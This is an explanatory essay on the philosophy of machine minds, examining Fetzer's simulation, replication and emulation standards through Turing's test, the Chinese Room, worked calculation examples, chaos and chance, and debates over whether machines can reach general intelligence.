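# Simulation, replication and emulation of minds, and whether silicon can meet the strongest standard

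## What does it take to show that a machine thinks?

Since the 1950s, much of the argument over whether machines can think has been about what would count as evidence. James H. Fetzer, a philosopher of science, distinguished three ways a machine could match a thinking being. Simulation means giving the same outputs for the same inputs. Replication means doing so by the same or similar processes, and emulation also requires the same kind of matter. A silicon computer fails the last standard because brains are not made of silicon. Philosophers disagree about whether that failure has any bearing on its having a mind.

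Fetzer taught at the University of Minnesota Duluth, wrote on the philosophy of science and the foundations of computer science and cognitive science, and was founding editor of the journal *Minds and Machines*. He set out the distinction in his 1990 book, *Artificial Intelligence: Its Scope and Limits*. In *People Are Not Machines* (2001), the computer scientist Valdemar Setzer enthusiastically reviewed Fetzer's 2001 collection of papers, *Computers and Cognition: Why Minds Are Not Machines*. Fetzer summarized the argument in a chapter on the philosophy of AI for Floridi's *The Blackwell Guide to the Philosophy of Computing and Information* (2004), and returned to it in a 2011 article, "Minds and Machines: Limits to Simulations of Thought and Action".

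### Turing's test

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced it with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight while an interrogator sends them questions and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that most later writers discuss, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person.

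The players in Turing's imitation game type their answers so that the interrogator cannot judge them by voice or appearance. Turing wanted to separate intellectual capacities from physical ones, and he saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. He also excluded the machine's inner workings from the test. He allowed machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they operated because they had developed them largely by experiment, which is a fair description of today's language models. The interrogator therefore has only the questions and answers to go on.

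Turing saw that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, but replied that nobody need worry about it if a machine does play the imitation game well. Machines that fail the test because they think in an alien way are no problem once other machines pass, but his reply doesn't deal with a machine that passes without thinking.

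Turing comes closest to that second case in his answer to the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing answered that on the extreme form of this view nobody could know that anyone else thinks. People get by on "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and examiners find out by question and answer whether a student has understood something or learnt it by rote. This is reasonable up to a point, but an examiner relies partly on already knowing that the student is a human being with a brain much like the examiner's own, and someone questioning a machine has no such knowledge to rely on.

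Philosophers disagree about how much Turing meant to claim. On the behaviourist reading, playing the imitation game well is all there is to thinking, while on the inductive reading it is evidence of thinking. Diane Proudfoot, in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, rejects both as inconsistent with remarks Turing made in 1948 and 1952. She proposes that he took intelligence to depend on how observers respond to a thing. Graham Oppy and David Dowe, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, favour a probabilistic version, in which success in many long games against skilled opponents should greatly raise one's confidence that a machine thinks, and success in a single short game should hardly raise it at all. Theirs is the easiest of these readings to defend, because it can be true even if some mindless thing could in principle pass.

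Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of picking correctly after five minutes. People often quote these figures as the pass mark, but they are part of his forecast, not of the test. The forecast was badly wrong for the year 2000, and as late as 2024 Proudfoot wrote in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that the many claims about machines passing had so far been premature. Then Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran a randomised, controlled three-party game in which each interrogator questioned a person and a program side by side. When OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a persona, interrogators judged it, rather than the real person, to be the human in 73 per cent of games, according to *Who are you?* (2026).

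However, the result depended heavily on the persona prompt. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that some models still passed when the games were lengthened to fifteen minutes, but by a narrower margin. A separate attempt at the three-player game found the opposite result. Still, machines can now pass for people in short typed conversations, and the dispute is over what passing shows.

### The Chinese Room

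The best-known argument that a machine's answers are poor evidence that it thinks comes from the American philosopher John Searle. He was responding to claims about a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, the program could answer that he had not eaten it, though the story never says so. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined doing the program's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People hand him a story and some questions in Chinese, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still has no idea that the story is about a hamburger.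 Searle argued that a computer running the program has nothing he lacks, so it understands nothing either.

Fetzer's 2004 retelling has three occupants, C, D and E. C is fluent in Chinese, and reads and understands each question before writing a reply. D knows no Chinese, but looks up each incoming row of marks in a table and copies out the matching row. If D is quick and careful, the people outside cannot tell D's answers from C's. E is a computer with a suitable program that takes in and sends out the same marks as C and D.

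C and D give the same answer to every question, but C does so by knowing what the words mean and D by comparing shapes. Two systems can therefore perform identically while using different processes, so their performance alone doesn't show whether they use the same process.

Fetzer called this a "devastating counterexample" to Turing's test. It does defeat the behaviourist reading, but it weakens the inductive reading much less, because good evidence can still mislead in odd cases, and D is a very odd case. The philosopher Ned Block had described a similar machine in 1981, which commentators nicknamed Blockhead. Drew McDermott later calculated that a table for a conversation of only fifty exchanges would need about 10^22,278 entries, more than the observable universe could hold. A machine that keeps up a long conversation is therefore not working from such a table, though it might, as Oppy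 and Dowe acknowledge, be doing something else that falls short of thinking.

It also weakens the case for grouping E with D. Fetzer grouped them because the computer's program might be an automated look-up table. That possibility is enough to support his conclusion that matching performance does not guarantee a matching mind, but it does not show that E has no mind. To show that, one would have to know what process E runs, and most programs compute their replies instead of looking them up.

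Searle would not have drawn Fetzer's conclusion, which is more modest than Searle's own and therefore harder to reject. Searle wrote that two machines with the same inputs and outputs may run on different formal principles, but "that is not the point at all". He claimed that no formal principles are sufficient for understanding, because a person could follow all of them and understand nothing. If he is right, a program that copied C's thinking step by step would fail to understand, just as D's table does.

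It even survives the most common answer to Searle, the systems reply, which grants that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would then contain two subsystems, one of which does understand Chinese. Even if they are right, and D together with the table understands Chinese in some sense, the combination still arrives at its answers differently from C.

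### Functions, algorithms and implementations

In the chapter after Fetzer's in Floridi's guide, the philosopher Brian McLaughlin defines some terms from the theory of computation that are needed to discuss "the same process". A function pairs each input with exactly one output. Multiplication, for instance, pairs 12 and 15 with 180. An algorithm is a procedure that is certain to produce the output in a finite number of steps, none of which requires ingenuity. One algorithm for multiplication is the method children learn at school, which multiplies 12 by 5 to get 60 and 12 by 10 to get 120, then adds the two to get 180. Another starts with 12 and adds 12 to it fourteen times. An implementation physically carries out the steps, whether with pencil and paper or with transistors.

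Someone who sees only the answer 180 cannot tell which algorithm produced it or what sort of machine ran the algorithm. Seeing more sums would not settle the matter, because every computable function has infinitely many algorithms, and each algorithm has infinitely many possible implementations. The neuroscientist David Marr treated the function, the algorithm and the implementation as three separate levels of analysis.

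Whether an operation counts as a step or a function depends on the problem. "Multiply 12 by 5" is a single step in the school method, but it is also a function with its own algorithms. Two calculators might both follow the school method but handle that step quite differently, so whether they share a process depends on how finely one describes them.

Each step in a computation can be carried out without a mind. For example, an electronic circuit called an AND-gate passes current along its output wire only when current arrives on both of its input wires. If we read current as "true", the gate computes the logical function "and". Computationalists hope to account for thinking by combining many mindless steps like this one.

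Computationalism usually holds that thinking is computation, so a brain thinks by running algorithms. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher whose *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind* replies to Fetzer's 2011 article, considers this claim stronger than necessary. He prefers to say that cognition is computable, meaning that some algorithm or family of algorithms produces the same outputs as a thinker's mind, however the brain produces them. Computationalism in this sense would still stand even if neuroscientists discovered that brains do not compute. Rapaport also holds that anything that implements the cognitive computations would itself be cognitive. Searle rejects this additional claim. Without it, the computability of cognition implies only that a machine could produce the right outputs, not that it would think.

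A related thesis, multiple realizability, holds that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems. Rapaport compares this to flight, which birds and aeroplanes achieve with very different equipment. Turing made a similar point when he remarked that Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a computer was entirely mechanical, so the electricity common to brains and modern computers cannot matter much in theory. McLaughlin writes that if the computational theory of mind is true, a silicon mind is at least logically possible, but whether anyone can build one is an open empirical question. Critics have turned the thesis into an objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions a computer made from buckets of water, and it is hard to believe that buckets could be in pain, however well arranged.

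### Strong and weak AI

Searle distinguished weak AI from strong AI, and the labels have stuck. According to weak AI, computers are useful tools for studying the mind, which hardly anyone disputes. According to strong AI, a computer with the right program literally has a mind, and its program explains how human beings do what it does. In Fetzer's terms, weak AI offers simulations of minds, while strong AI claims to offer replications. AI researchers draw a similar line among their goals. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* follows, distinguishes building systems that act like humans from building systems that think like humans.

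The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that strong AI and computationalism often go together, but neither implies the other. Some artificial computation might be thought even if some human thought is not computation, and all thought might be computation even if our machines perform the wrong sort. Fetzer spent much of his career arguing that human minds are not computers. If his arguments succeed, they refute computationalism in its usual form, but he would still need another argument to show that no computer can think.

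### Thinking and feeling

Here, "mentality" means having thoughts, beliefs and other cognitive states, and "consciousness" means felt experience. Writers in this debate, including Searle, shift between the two. His 1980 paper was about understanding a story, but by 2010 he was describing its conclusion as one about consciousness and intentionality (a thought's being about something). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support this change, because a program might produce understanding without consciousness, and a robot might have the consciousness of a dog without understanding language.

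Fetzer's arguments are mostly about mentality, and he denied that self-awareness is essential to it. He defined being conscious as being able to use signs of a given kind with nothing preventing their use, a definition that leaves out feeling. Block was more concerned with feeling. In a 1978 paper, he imagined the whole population of China telephoning one another in the same pattern as neurons in a brain activate one another. He mainly asked whether such a nation could collectively be in pain when none of the callers felt any. A reader may be sure that it could not, yet unsure whether it could understand a story.

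## What do simulation, replication and emulation each require?

Fetzer's three terms name relations between two systems, and each adds a condition to the one before it. Rapaport sets them out with references to Fetzer's 1990 book and his work of 2001 and 2011. For two systems and some range of inputs, they come to this:

1. The systems simulate one another if they give the same output for every input in the range.
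2. They replicate one another if they simulate one another "by the same or similar processes".
3. They emulate one another if they replicate one another and also "are composed of the same kind of stuff".

Each definition contains the previous one, so systems that emulate one another also replicate one another, and systems that replicate one another also simulate one another. The reverse doesn't hold, because two systems can produce the same outputs by different processes, or share a process but differ in material. A system that gives the wrong outputs therefore fails all three standards, while one that differs only in its material fails only emulation. Sharing a material isn't enough to meet any of the standards, because emulation also requires a shared process.

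Fetzer's definitions also make each relation symmetric, so if x simulates y, then y simulates x. In ordinary speech, a flight simulator simulates an aeroplane, but the aeroplane doesn't simulate the simulator. The Open University's free online course *Machines, minds and computers* keeps his three conditions but applies them to models of natural systems, which restores the one-way sense.

### Five machines and one calculation

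The greatest common divisor of two whole numbers is the largest whole number that divides both without a remainder. For 48 and 18 it is 6. Five hypothetical machines can find it, four with silicon chips and one with brass gears.

The table chip stores the answer for every pair of numbers from 1 to 100, which takes ten thousand entries. Given 48 and 18, it looks up the entry for that pair and outputs 6.

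The factor chip breaks both numbers into primes and multiplies together the primes they share:

- 48 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3
- 18 = 2 × 3 × 3
- shared: 2 × 3 = 6

The first Euclid chip uses the method in Euclid's *Elements*. It divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller number by the remainder, and carries on until nothing is left over:

- 48 = 2 × 18 + 12
- 18 = 1 × 12 + 6
- 12 = 2 × 6 + 0

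The answer is 6, the last remainder before zero. The method works because 12 is what remains of 48 after taking away two 18s, so any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides 12, and any number that divides both 18 and 12 also divides 48. The pair 48 and 18 therefore has the same common divisors as 18 and 12, which has the same ones as 12 and 6, and the largest of those is 6.

The second Euclid chip, from a different manufacturer, follows the same three lines. The gear machine follows them too, using toothed wheels instead of transistors.

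Simulation requires machines to agree across a stated range of inputs, here the numbers from 1 to 100. A machine that always displayed 6 would be right about 48 and 18 but wrong about 48 and 20, where the answer is 4. If someone extends the range to 1,000, the table chip stops simulating the others because it has no entries for most of the new pairs, although nothing inside it has changed. Within the original range, the ten possible pairs of machines compare as follows.

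| Pair | Simulate one another? | Replicate one another? | Emulate one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table chip and factor chip | Yes | No | No |
| Table chip and any of the three Euclid machines | Yes | No | No |
| Factor chip and any of the three Euclid machines | Yes | No | No |
| First and second Euclid chips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gear machine and either Euclid chip | Yes | Yes | No |

The table chip and the first Euclid chip are both silicon, but neither emulates the other because they use different processes. The gear machine uses the same process as the Euclid chips and fails to emulate them only because it is made of brass.

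Even the "Yes" for simulation involves some interpretation. The gear machine shows its answer as the position of a wheel, and a chip shows it as a pattern of voltages. These are the same output only if we read both as the number 6. This is harmless for numbers but may not be for other things. Rapaport agrees that a simulated hurricane doesn't get real people wet, though it might wet simulated people inside the same program. A hurricane produces wind and rain, while a weather program produces figures for them. On a literal reading of Fetzer's definition, the program therefore doesn't simulate the hurricane unless a figure for rainfall counts as the same output as rain.

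Rapaport thinks that information processes are different. He quotes the cognitive scientist Shimon Edelman, who observed that simulating the addition of 2 and 3 gives a result just as good as actually adding them. Rapaport extends this to cognition and concludes that a simulation of thinking would be thinking. The extension works only if thinking is an information process in the way addition is, which Fetzer would not grant.

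### "Same" or "same or similar"?

Fetzer's wording of the second condition varied. In his 2004 chapter for Floridi's guide, replications give the same outputs from the same inputs "by means of the same processes or procedures". Yet on the next page he requires only that a machine with human mental abilities use "the same or similar" mechanisms, and he allows the inputs and outputs to be similar too. He had also used "similar" in *The TTT is not the Final Word* (1993), his reply to the psychologist Stevan Harnad's proposal to test whether a robot could do everything a person can do, with objects as well as with words. There he argued that two systems have similar intellectual processes only if their unobservable processes are similar. The strict wording of 2004 therefore looks like an abbreviation rather than a change of mind.

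The 2004 chapter also mistakenly describes emulations as systems that "yield the same inputs from the same outputs". Fetzer must have meant the same outputs from the same inputs. Taken literally, the phrase would require a machine to recover 48 and 18 from their greatest common divisor, 6, which is impossible because infinitely many other pairs, such as 12 and 18, have the same greatest common divisor. The same sentence describes emulations as "made of the same matter", where the other versions refer to the same kind of stuff. This must also mean the same kind of matter, since two chips never contain the very same atoms.

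The definition of replication needs the words "or similar" after "same". As McLaughlin notes, every computable function has infinitely many algorithms, if only because one can always add steps that contribute nothing. Suppose an engineer alters the second Euclid chip so that it adds 1 to each remainder and then subtracts it again. Strictly speaking, the chip now runs a different algorithm, so without "or similar" it would no longer count as replicating the first chip, even though hardly anyone would think the change mattered.

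But once similar processes count, someone has to decide how similar they must be, and this is the first of Rapaport's complaints. There are several intermediate cases even for greatest common divisors. One version of Euclid's method uses subtraction instead of division, and keeps taking the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal:

- 48 and 18
- 30 and 18
- 12 and 18
- 12 and 6
- 6 and 6

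This passes through 12 and 6, as the division method does, but also through 30, which does not appear in the three lines of division. Another version, the binary method, halves numbers wherever it can. Since 48 and 18 are both even, it halves both to get 24 and 9 and sets aside a 2. It halves 24 three times to get 3, subtracts 3 from 9 to get 6, and halves that to get 3. The two numbers are now equal, and multiplying 3 by the 2 set aside gives 6. The binary method subtracts, as the subtraction method does, but Euclid's method has no halving step.

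Someone might reasonably call the division method similar to the subtraction method, and the subtraction method similar to the binary one, but deny that the division method is similar to the binary one. Exact sameness rules this out, because if x has the same process as y, and y the same as z, then x has the same process as z. Each machine therefore belongs to exactly one group. With similarity the groups can overlap, and a long enough chain of small differences could connect the Euclid chip to almost anything that gives the right answers. Fetzer's looser wording is more sensible, but it needs a measure of similarity, which his definitions don't include.

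### How many processes?

A mind does many things, and Rapaport's second complaint is that the definition of replication doesn't specify how many of them a machine has to do in the same way.

He also discusses greatest common divisors, though for a different purpose. He expects almost everyone, including Fetzer, to agree that a calculator that finds them does not understand what it is doing. But he and his former student Albert Goldfain hold that a computer could understand them as well as an algebra student does if it had the relevant mathematical definitions and could explain its reasoning. Fetzer would disagree. Whoever is right, a student who works out the three divisions shares one process with the Euclid chip but, unlike the chip, can also explain what a divisor is, notice a slip and see why the method works.

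Part of the difference between the chip and the student shows up under simulation. If the inputs include the question "What is a divisor?", the chip can't answer and fails the first condition. Widening the range of inputs therefore captures some of the difference that Rapaport wants to capture by counting processes. It can't capture all of it, because a machine might answer every question by methods quite unlike the student's. Anyone who says that a machine replicates a mind, and not just a piece of arithmetic, still has to say which of the mind's processes must match.

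People don't always replicate one another either. One student may factorise 48 and 18 while another divides. By the table above, they only simulate one another on this problem, but nobody concludes that one of them has no mind. So if replication is the right standard for having a mind, it must concern something the two students share that is more general than the method they use for each task.

### A machine that runs another machine

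Rapaport's hardest case involves two Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by following a table of rules. A dedicated machine has a table for a single job, such as finding greatest common divisors, while a universal machine has a table that lets it follow other machines' tables. To find the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, the universal machine is given both numbers and the dedicated machine's rules on its tape, and it looks up each rule and carries it out. Rapaport asks whether the universal machine emulates the dedicated one, whether the dedicated machine emulates the universal one, and whether two copies of the dedicated machine emulate each other.

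The first two questions must have the same answer, since Fetzer's relations are symmetric. The question about the copies is harder than it looks because Turing machines are abstract, as Fetzer points out in his 2004 chapter, and abstract things aren't made of anything. The condition about matter therefore applies only to built machines. Two copies built in silicon would emulate each other on any reasonable reading.

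Suppose an engineer also builds the universal machine in silicon, with a tape long enough for the job. Whether it simulates the dedicated machine depends on whether its program counts as part of the machine or as input. If the program is part of the machine, both machines take in two numbers and give out their greatest common divisor. If the program is input, the machines don't take the same inputs, because the dedicated machine takes only the two numbers.

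The processes raise a similar difficulty. The universal machine applies the same rules as the dedicated machine, in the same order, but first searches its tape for each rule, which the dedicated machine never does. If we list only the rules applied, the processes are the same and the machines emulate one another. The processes differ if we list every movement along the tape, and then the machines don't even replicate one another. Both lists are correct, and Fetzer's definitions don't specify which to compare, so Rapaport's question has no single answer.

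The same question arises for real computers. An ordinary computer, much like the universal machine, does whatever its current program specifies. The question therefore applies to the two Euclid chips if the first is purpose-built for computing greatest common divisors and the second is a general-purpose chip running a program.

### The level of description

The two Euclid chips have a "Yes" in every column of the table, but this depends on describing them as dividing. Suppose the first chip divides by repeated subtraction. To divide 48 by 18, it subtracts 18 to get 30, then subtracts 18 again to get 12. The second chip doubles 18 to get 36 and subtracts once, which also leaves 12. Both chips get a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 12, so they have taken the same step at the level of divisions. Their steps differ at the level of subtractions, where one passes through 30 and the other through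 36. If that difference is too great for their processes to count as similar, the chips neither replicate nor emulate one another, even though both are silicon.

According to Rapaport, each instruction in an algorithm must be something that the person or machine executing it can already do, so what counts as one step depends on the machine. He also notes that one written instruction, such as "add 1 to x a hundred times", can produce a hundred operations, so the number of steps depends on whether one counts instructions or operations.

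The Open University's examples have the same problem. It classes an electronic calculator as a simulation of human arithmetic because the calculator works in binary and people don't. McLaughlin likewise treats binary and decimal addition as different algorithms. On a coarser description they are alike, since both can add one column at a time from the right and carry when necessary. Setzer considers a program that adds large numbers this way in decimal. He says it would match what people do on paper, but nobody knows how a person adds the two digits within a column. He concludes that the human method shouldn't be called an algorithm at all. His example supports only the narrower conclusion that the person and the program share a process at the level of columns, and that nobody knows whether they share one for adding the digits within each column.

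The course counts a chess program as a replication, because the program explicitly represents the pieces, the board and the legal moves. This is fair for a model of the game, but less so for a model of a player. According to Setzer, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 could test 36 billion moves in the three minutes allowed per turn. He guesses that Kasparov might manage 200.

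Whether two machines are made of the same material also depends on the level at which we describe them. The two Euclid chips are both called silicon, but chips also contain metal wiring and traces of other elements, which may differ between manufacturers, so the chips could count as different materials if we list every ingredient. If we classify them more broadly as semiconductors, they are the same material as a gallium arsenide chip, which contains no silicon. At an even broader level, brass and silicon are the same material because both consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, so the gear machine emulates the Euclid chips at that level.

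Nobody uses the word so broadly, and the Open University's example of an emulation suggests why. In the early 1950s Stanley Miller, at the University of Chicago, investigated what chemical reactions had taken place on the early Earth. He heated water to represent the oceans, circulated its vapour with methane, ammonia and hydrogen to represent the atmosphere, and passed an electrical discharge through the gases to represent lightning. The experiment produced several amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The Open University course calls it an emulation because Miller used the chemicals that may actually have been present. The early Earth was not inside a flask, but this doesn't matter, because the flask only held the gases. A chemist chooses the level of description by asking which materials affect the result.

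Miller's experiment is an emulation only if he chose the right gases and his flask gave the same outputs as the early Earth. The outputs have to match because emulation includes simulation. We can only assume that they do, because nobody has a record of what the early Earth produced, which is what Miller was trying to find out.

### Which level should count?

If the level can change the verdict, a fair comparison needs a reason for choosing one. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a paper prompted by computer hardware with artificial neurons and synapses, uses the word "relevant" for this. A simulation of a brain shares only a mathematical structure with it, whereas a duplicate has the same relevant measurable properties and the same relevant causal processes. This distinction doesn't match Fetzer's. The gear machine and the Euclid chips appear to share only a mathematical structure,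 so the paper would presumably class as simulation what Fetzer could call replication. But the word "relevant" doesn't specify which properties count. For a greatest common divisor, they are whichever ones affect the answer, but people disagree about which ones are relevant to a mind.

Computationalists have a more specific proposal. McLaughlin describes basic cognitive algorithms, which a system carries out without carrying out any other cognitive algorithm. Below these there are only mindless operations, like the opening and closing of a gate. It would be natural to compare minds at the level of the basic cognitive algorithms and ignore differences lower down. Rapaport's idea that the mind is a virtual machine suggests a similar approach. A virtual machine is a machine that exists as a program running on another machine. Rapaport's example is a phone app that reproduces a Nintendo Game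 Boy. Anyone comparing the app with the original console would look at what happens in the games, and perhaps at the console's instructions, but not at the phone's battery.

This is a good answer if the mind works by computation, which Fetzer denied. Even a computationalist may find it hard to apply, because there may be no single level at which to compare a whole mind with a machine. McLaughlin notes that the brain runs different algorithms at different scales, and that nobody yet knows whether all cognitive functions use elements of the same scale.

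Fetzer thought simulations "clearly too weak" a standard and emulations "clearly too strong", which leaves replication. But replication differs from the other two only when the process is described at an intermediate level of detail. A very coarse description, such as taking in two numbers and giving out their greatest common divisor, fits all five machines, so at that level replicating is no more than simulating. A very fine description, such as a certain sequence of electrical changes in silicon transistors, cannot fit the gear machine, and at that level nothing can replicate a Euclid chip without also emulating it.

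Fetzer allowed in 2004 that replication may sometimes require emulation, when a difference in matter affects the laws that govern the process. Experiments could provide evidence about whether it does. But describing thinking in terms of the chemistry of neurons guarantees by wording alone that only neurons can replicate it, without showing that thinking needs that chemistry.

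## Can a machine simulate a particular person's behaviour?

Simulation is the weakest of Fetzer's standards, and for years he accepted that machines could meet it. In work from 2001 to 2010 that Rapaport cites, Fetzer held that programmers could make machines perform more and more like humans without ever making them think. In *Minds and Machines* (2011), he argued that no machine can match even the outward behaviour of real people living their lives. The two positions are compatible if the first is about human behaviour in general and the second is about the behaviour of a particular person.

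### What behaviour depends on

According to Fetzer, what people do depends on their motives, beliefs, ethics, abilities, capabilities and opportunities. Suppose Anna is driving to work and sees a cyclist with a flat tyre. Whether she stops may depend on how much she minds being late, whether she thinks he is hurt, whether she believes people owe strangers help, and whether she knows how to mend a puncture. Fetzer lists capabilities separately from abilities, presumably because someone who knows how to mend a puncture still can't do it with a broken wrist. Anna also needs the opportunity to help, which she wouldn't have if she took another road.

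A machine that simulates Anna has to do what she would do in every situation in the agreed range. Fetzer described ontic obstacles to this, which are in the world, and epistemic obstacles, which are in our knowledge. The ontic obstacles are that the influences on Anna interact in complicated ways, their combination is unique to her, and some of their effects may be due to chance. The epistemic obstacles are that nobody has a list of Anna's motives and beliefs, and she couldn't supply a complete one because some of the influences on her are unconscious. Fetzer thought scripted behaviour, such as ordering in a restaurant, looks easier to match, but he pointed out that a real customer may depart from the script.

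Rapaport replies that a program can take personal influences into account. He and Karen Ehrlich built one that works out the meaning of an unfamiliar word from the surrounding text and the reader's prior beliefs, so that different beliefs lead to different meanings. This is a good answer to the claim that a personal history cannot affect a program. It doesn't help with simulating Anna, because someone would first have to find out her history.

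Fetzer once thought that computers would fail to simulate people because they have no minds. By 2011 he thought the obstacles applied "even to other systems that have mentality". If he is right, Anna's sister can't simulate her either, so a machine's failure to simulate Anna is no evidence that the machine lacks a mind.

### Two runs of one calculation

Some processes are chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start leads to a large one later. Fetzer mentions the Mariner 1 spacecraft, whose loss people have blamed on one wrong punctuation mark in a program, though accounts of the mistake differ. Arithmetic gives a cleaner example, in which we start with a number x between 0 and 1, calculate 4x(1 − x), and repeat the calculation on each result. Starting from 0.3 gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, then 4 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.5376, and so on. The second run below starts from 0.3001. The figures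 are rounded to four decimal places.

| Step | Run from 0.3 | Run from 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8402 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5372 |
| 3 | 0.9943 | 0.9945 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0860 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.3143 |
| 7 | 0.8716 | 0.8621 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 |
| 9 | 0.9890 | 0.9976 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0096 |
| 11 | 0.1661 | 0.0381 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 |
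| 13 | 0.9883 | 0.5002 |
| 14 | 0.0464 | 1.0000 |

For the first nine steps, the second run looks like a slightly inaccurate copy of the first. By step 12 the two no longer look alike, and at step 14 they are at opposite ends of the range. The gap sometimes shrinks, but on average it doubles with each step, so measuring the starting value a thousand times more accurately keeps the runs close for only about ten more steps.

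Nothing in this calculation is random, and a machine that started from exactly 0.3 would match the first run for ever. A perfect simulation is therefore possible, but someone who can measure the starting value only approximately doesn't know enough to build it. The calculation also shows that being unpredictable is not the same as being free, because each number in the table determines the next. It is therefore not an example of free will, although Fetzer suggested that his article could be read as an essay on that subject.

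Anna may not be like this. Fetzer raises chaos as a possibility but does not measure it in anyone. In a 2023 review of a book discussed below, the philosopher Jonathan Simon notes that researchers still debate how chaotic a healthy brain is.

### Chance

Fetzer also allows that the same cause may produce different effects on different occasions. Suppose that each morning Anna has a 70 per cent chance of making tea and a 30 per cent chance of making coffee, whatever she did the day before. A perfect duplicate of Anna would have the same chances. On any given morning, both make tea with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both make coffee with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so they agree 58 per cent of the time. The probability that they agree ten mornings in a row is 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4 per cent. So if people's behaviour involves chance, even a perfect duplicate of Anna would almost certainly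 fail to simulate her in Fetzer's sense.

The duplicate does match her probabilities, though, so over a year both would make tea on about 70 per cent of mornings. It would be natural to amend Fetzer's definition so that two systems simulate one another if they have the same probability of giving each output for each input. Chance in a person's behaviour would not prevent a machine from meeting that standard.

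Exact matching can also give a higher score to a machine that behaves less like the person. A machine that always makes tea matches Anna's choice on 70 per cent of mornings, more often than her duplicate does, even though it never makes coffee.

### Landgrebe and Smith

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith draw a much bolder conclusion from a related argument. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they defend the thesis of their 2022 book that machines will never have general intelligence. They argue that a computer can only run a model of something, and that no available mathematics can model human beings well enough, because human beings are complex systems. Complex systems in their sense change their parts and boundaries over time, draw on outside energy that keeps them from settling down, depend on their surroundings, and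 are non-ergodic.

In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. The chaotic calculation above is ergodic. In almost every long run, a third of the values are below 0.25, a third are between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third are above 0.75. Even the two short runs in the table have five values in each part. So someone can know how the values in a run are usually distributed without being able to predict the run.

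Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite case with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. For someone who starts with £100 and plays twice, the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, a gain of 5 per cent a round, but three of the four results are losses. In the long run almost every player's money shrinks towards zero, so the average across players is a poor guide to what happens to any one of them.

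Machine learning normally assumes that new cases will resemble the ones a system learned from. If people and their surroundings keep changing, as Landgrebe and Smith maintain, then a good record on past cases doesn't guarantee success on future ones. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't prove that the system will fail. A non-ergodic process can also be possible to model, since two multiplications and a coin toss describe the gamble completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept that real complex systems are not so simple. Their case therefore depends on the claim that nobody can find the rules for a human being.

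An obvious objection is that brains are physical and computers can, in principle, simulate physical systems. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can obtain the equations or the starting conditions, which would include the state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and an environment that constantly affects them. In Fetzer's terms, this obstacle is epistemic, since they don't claim that a brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them. They add that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory and would not forecast an open environment. But simulating Anna requires only one trajectory, because she has only one.

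Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that they have ruled out only the mathematics we have now. The book says that complex systems do not suit "any known type of mathematical model", and Rapaport points out that the argument also depends on there being no other types, which they don't prove. He also doubts that a machine needs such accurate models to act intelligently. People are imperfect drivers, for example, and a self-driving car need only have fewer serious accidents than they do. Simon also doubts that good enough approximations are out of reach, and mentions NASA's recent successes in sending spacecraft to asteroids. That example is weaker than Rapaport's, because an asteroid's path is far more regular than a person's life.

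### Some possible person

Simon's main reply is that copying one particular thing is different from making a new thing of the same type. (He calls both "emulation", though neither requires the same material.) Forecasters may be unable to predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Similarly, a machine might fail to predict anything Anna does and still behave like a person. Rapaport makes a similar point when he asks whose brain a machine is supposed to match. He says human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it.

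The table of numbers supports this reply. The run from 0.3001 is useless for predicting the run from 0.3, but it is still a valid run of the same calculation, and nobody would call it defective for diverging. Turing's test is similar, since a machine can pass it without resembling anyone the interrogator has met.

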